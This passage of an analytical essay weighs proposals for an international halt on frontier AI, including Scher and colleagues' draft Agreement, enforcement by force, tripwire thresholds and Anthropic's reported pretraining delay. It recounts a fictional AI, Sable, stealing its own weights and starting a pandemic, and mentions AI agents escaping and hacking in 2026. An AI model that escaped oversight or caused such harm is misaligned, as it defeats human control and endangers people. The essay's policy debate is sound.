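The chip limits would not remove these copies either. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep without monitoring, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. At one byte per weight, that is enough to run a model with more than a trillion weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so it would fit easily. This is why the draft limits the retraining of released models but not their use.

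Governments could still restrict the scale of use. If they decided that an open-weight model was too dangerous to run, they could ban it from every monitored datacentre and lower the number of chips that people may keep without inspection. Anyone with a hidden copy could then run it only on a small set of chips. That limit would help if the main danger came from thousands of copies working on AI research together, but much less if a single copy could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments would have to act on a model like that before its developer published the weights.

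## Objections that the plan asks too much or too little

The Agreement would require large sacrifices even if every released model kept running. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead and risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors. They accept these sacrifices because they think racing towards superintelligence is much more dangerous. Some critics reply that nobody has shown this, while others agree about the danger but think the plan leaves too much hardware in place.

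### Whether the danger is proven

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) calls their case vivid and intriguing, but "not a knockdown argument". He thinks they leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what people will do before the first superhuman AI exists.

On alignment, Kraus objects to comparing AI training with evolution, because nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause a training run, test the model and make changes. He also thinks near-future AIs might be capable enough to help with alignment research and still aligned enough not to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell which of its solutions were right.

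Neither side can prove its point yet, but during a halt researchers could still test part of Kraus's idea by asking existing models for help. They could not use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, as he also proposes, because no new models would be built.

Kraus also doubts that intelligence is the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights and starts a pandemic. He argues that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would have made both steps harder, and that other AIs could watch a system like Sable for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those other AIs on their side either. So this dispute depends largely on how hard alignment is.

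He also finds it implausible that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI during a plague lasting years. Visible harms could alarm the public and lead to regulation well before superintelligence arrives.

The presenter of a video about the book, writing in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, found the book compelling and finished it more worried than before. By contrast, Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work makes Newport's claim harder to defend, though it doesn't show that superintelligence will follow.

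Scher and colleagues argue that the case for a halt doesn't depend on extinction being nearly certain. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments should not accept even that. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths. Kraus himself grants that even a "small" chance is arguably too high.

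The 10% figure is less firmly supported than it sounds. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, so most saw a smaller one. But the argument doesn't depend much on the exact number, because half that risk would still mean an enormous expected loss.

The case for a halt depends largely on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction, and on whether a less drastic measure could reduce it as much. If a halt lowered the risk only from 10% to 9%, it would still save 83 million lives in expectation, but a war fought to enforce it could kill more people.

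The 10% argument also makes enforcement harder. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some country might be reckless enough to take those odds, but they expect a treaty to hold because leaders who understood the danger would regard building superintelligence as suicide. A government that put the risk at only 10% would have good reason to want everyone to stop, but it might also be tempted to cheat.

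### Force against countries that refuse

Yudkowsky's proposal for enforcing the moratorium caused much of the anger at his TIME essay. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that they should fear a war less than a broken moratorium, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some readers called this advocacy of violence, and others took it as a proposal for nuclear strikes.

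Yudkowsky answered both objections in notes over the next two days. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that anyone proposing a law should be honest about that, but that lawful force is not what people ordinarily mean by "violence". He said he had meant that governments should be ready to strike a datacentre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted countries to announce their intentions well in advance because, he said, unclear intentions had helped start both world wars. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, though he agreed that threatening a country that never signed the treaty would be extraordinary.

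Yudkowsky's notes refute the claim that he wanted nuclear strikes. The policy is still dangerous, because a conventional attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. He also writes that allies who believed a cluster might kill everyone should make their threat clear even if that belief was false. This is sensible advice for avoiding a miscalculation, but if the belief was false, the allies would be risking nuclear war to prevent a danger that didn't exist, so the doubts about the premise matter a great deal here.

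Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets a member state take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the Agreement, is violating it in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. The state may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

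The grounds for an attack are broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Governments need not prove intent when someone exceeds the training limits, so a country that trained a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could become a target, although an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Running a finished chatbot is not a ground for attack, but a country outside the Agreement that ran one on a large cluster without inspectors present might struggle to prove that it was doing nothing else.

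The check on misuse is also weak against the most powerful states. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues point to earlier attempts to stop weapons programmes, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These attacks show that governments are willing to use force to stop such programmes. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of what would happen if the offender were a nuclear power.

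Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to defy a united coalition of major powers. This is plausible if every nuclear power joins the coalition, but much less plausible if one of them refuses.

### Government power at home

Another objection is that the controls themselves could help create a dictatorship. Effective Altruism Forum writer dsj, who accepts that misaligned AI is a real risk, warns that AI could help make an authoritarian regime permanent. Draconian control over computing power might bring about that outcome, especially while democracies are weakening.

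In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar predicts that a "politburo" outside the control of courts and voters would monitor electricity use for signs of secret training, then start banning other technologies. Haldar complains that Yudkowsky made a run of podcast appearances without ever discussing what this would do to a free society.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of AI infrastructure and the power to track researchers, but they think the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, making their use transparent and having several countries control them. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear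 research.

This reply works best against someone who expects a company to build an obedient superintelligence soon. Scher and colleagues don't expect that, since they think nobody knows how to align one. For someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, the proper comparison is with today's governments. The Agreement would give those governments more power in return for protection against a distant risk.

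The draft has some protections, including asylum for whistleblowers and limits on how often inspectors may search suspected sites. But members take disputes to the Executive Council rather than an independent court, so Haldar's worry about accountability still stands. The halt would also leave governments free to use existing models for surveillance or propaganda, because the draft restricts AI development and not those uses.

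### Waiting for clearer danger

Some people who take the risk seriously would rather prepare to stop than stop now. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a sketch of "tripwires", dangerous abilities that would trigger a response once a model showed them. One possible test is whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers would set each tripwire by educated guess and adjust it as they learned more.

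The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* makes the more definite proposal that developers halt when an independent body finds that METR's "time horizon" has passed two months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take people. The author agrees that an immediate pause would be ideal but thinks politicians would find it easier to accept a future threshold.

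Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so a line drawn at some future point might come too late. Finding a good line is hard. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that smooth progress can have sudden results. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, the reaction has almost died out after a thousand rounds. If each leads to 1.01, it has grown about 21,000-fold. Someone who watched the average rise from 0.97 to 0.99 would see nothing alarming.

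Kraus doubts that AI has such a threshold. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones able to kill everyone. Without that break, developers could keep learning from each generation. The chain reaction shows that a sharp threshold is possible and that a smooth graph of past progress can't rule one out, but it isn't evidence that AI development has one.

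People might also fail to act on a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still debate whether a laboratory leak caused the COVID pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of this should have been enough to get the riskiest experiments banned, but such research continued largely unrestricted. They expect companies to respond to an AI disaster by saying that the world needs better AI for its defence.

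No government halted frontier development after the escapes and hacking by AI agents in 2026, which partly supports them. But those incidents did far less damage than a pandemic, so they don't show how governments would react to a catastrophe.

Delay would also make a halt harder to carry out. More chips would spread around the world, and governments might build secret datacentres that inspectors would struggle to find. Every model released in the meantime would count as an existing model when the halt began, so a government that waited for clear danger might have to withdraw models that an earlier halt would have prevented.

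This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't prove that the full halt must start today. Scher and colleagues themselves describe a possible six-stage path. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, information sharing and chip tracking, and the full Agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage.

### Leaving the chips in place

The opposite complaint is that the plan is too permissive. If datacentres keep their chips, a government that decides to break the Agreement already has most of what it needs to build a superintelligence. Other countries would have to act within the breakout time, which is the time between that decision and a working system.

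The training limit gives little protection once inspectors have lost control of a site. By a rough calculation, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip example, 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than three hours and perform a thousand times as much computation in about four months. If inspectors had slowed the connections between the chips, the government would first have to replace the cables, which would take time and might be noticeable. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would require, so nobody can say how long the whole breakout would take.

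Scher and colleagues raise the objection that their own plan asks too little because it lets countries keep their AI chips under monitoring. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, and other countries would find it much easier to intervene. They still prefer monitoring because they believe inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, and they don't think a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost" of turning all the chips off. Letting countries keep their chips also gives them a reason to join.

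For existing models, whether the chips are destroyed or kept under inspection matters more than any rule about training. Destroying them would take every large chatbot service offline, even if no law banned any model, though small open-weight models would survive on home computers. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but had little faith in inspectors could reasonably prefer destruction. The halt on training would then, in practice, also take large existing models out of use.

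As an intermediate measure, American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's datacentres that would permanently disable the chips, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Scher and colleagues mention both options but leave them out of the draft. The draft does require a country that leaves the Agreement to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters, including those that run chatbots.

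### Others who would keep existing models

PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, takes a position close to MIRI's on released models. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, "almost all currently existing AI" would stay legal under its proposal, as would most future models. PauseAI wants to ban more powerful general systems until people can build provably safe AI under democratic control. Its proposal seems more permissive toward future models than MIRI's draft, which sets a low cap on new training runs. PauseAI doesn't say which existing systems the word "almost" might exclude.

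ControlAI, another campaign group, wants to prohibit superintelligence rather than ban datacentres. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* classes current AI systems as "precursors" to superintelligence, which could be a reason to remove them, but also as dual-use, with military uses as well as benefits for fields such as biology. None of the best-known campaigners for a halt appears to advocate withdrawing released models.

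Anthropic has shown on a small scale how a developer can delay a new model and keep selling its old ones. In an essay on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current models remain available. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.

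Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next AI model, although the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions only its release. Postponing training is closer to what MIRI wants than postponing a release, but a company can bear a delay of "at least six weeks" much more easily than one that might last decades. Anthropic's shares even rose on the news.

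Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic hopes other companies will do the same. Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait limits what the company may do with a model it has already trained, the kind of control MIRI's draft mostly avoids.
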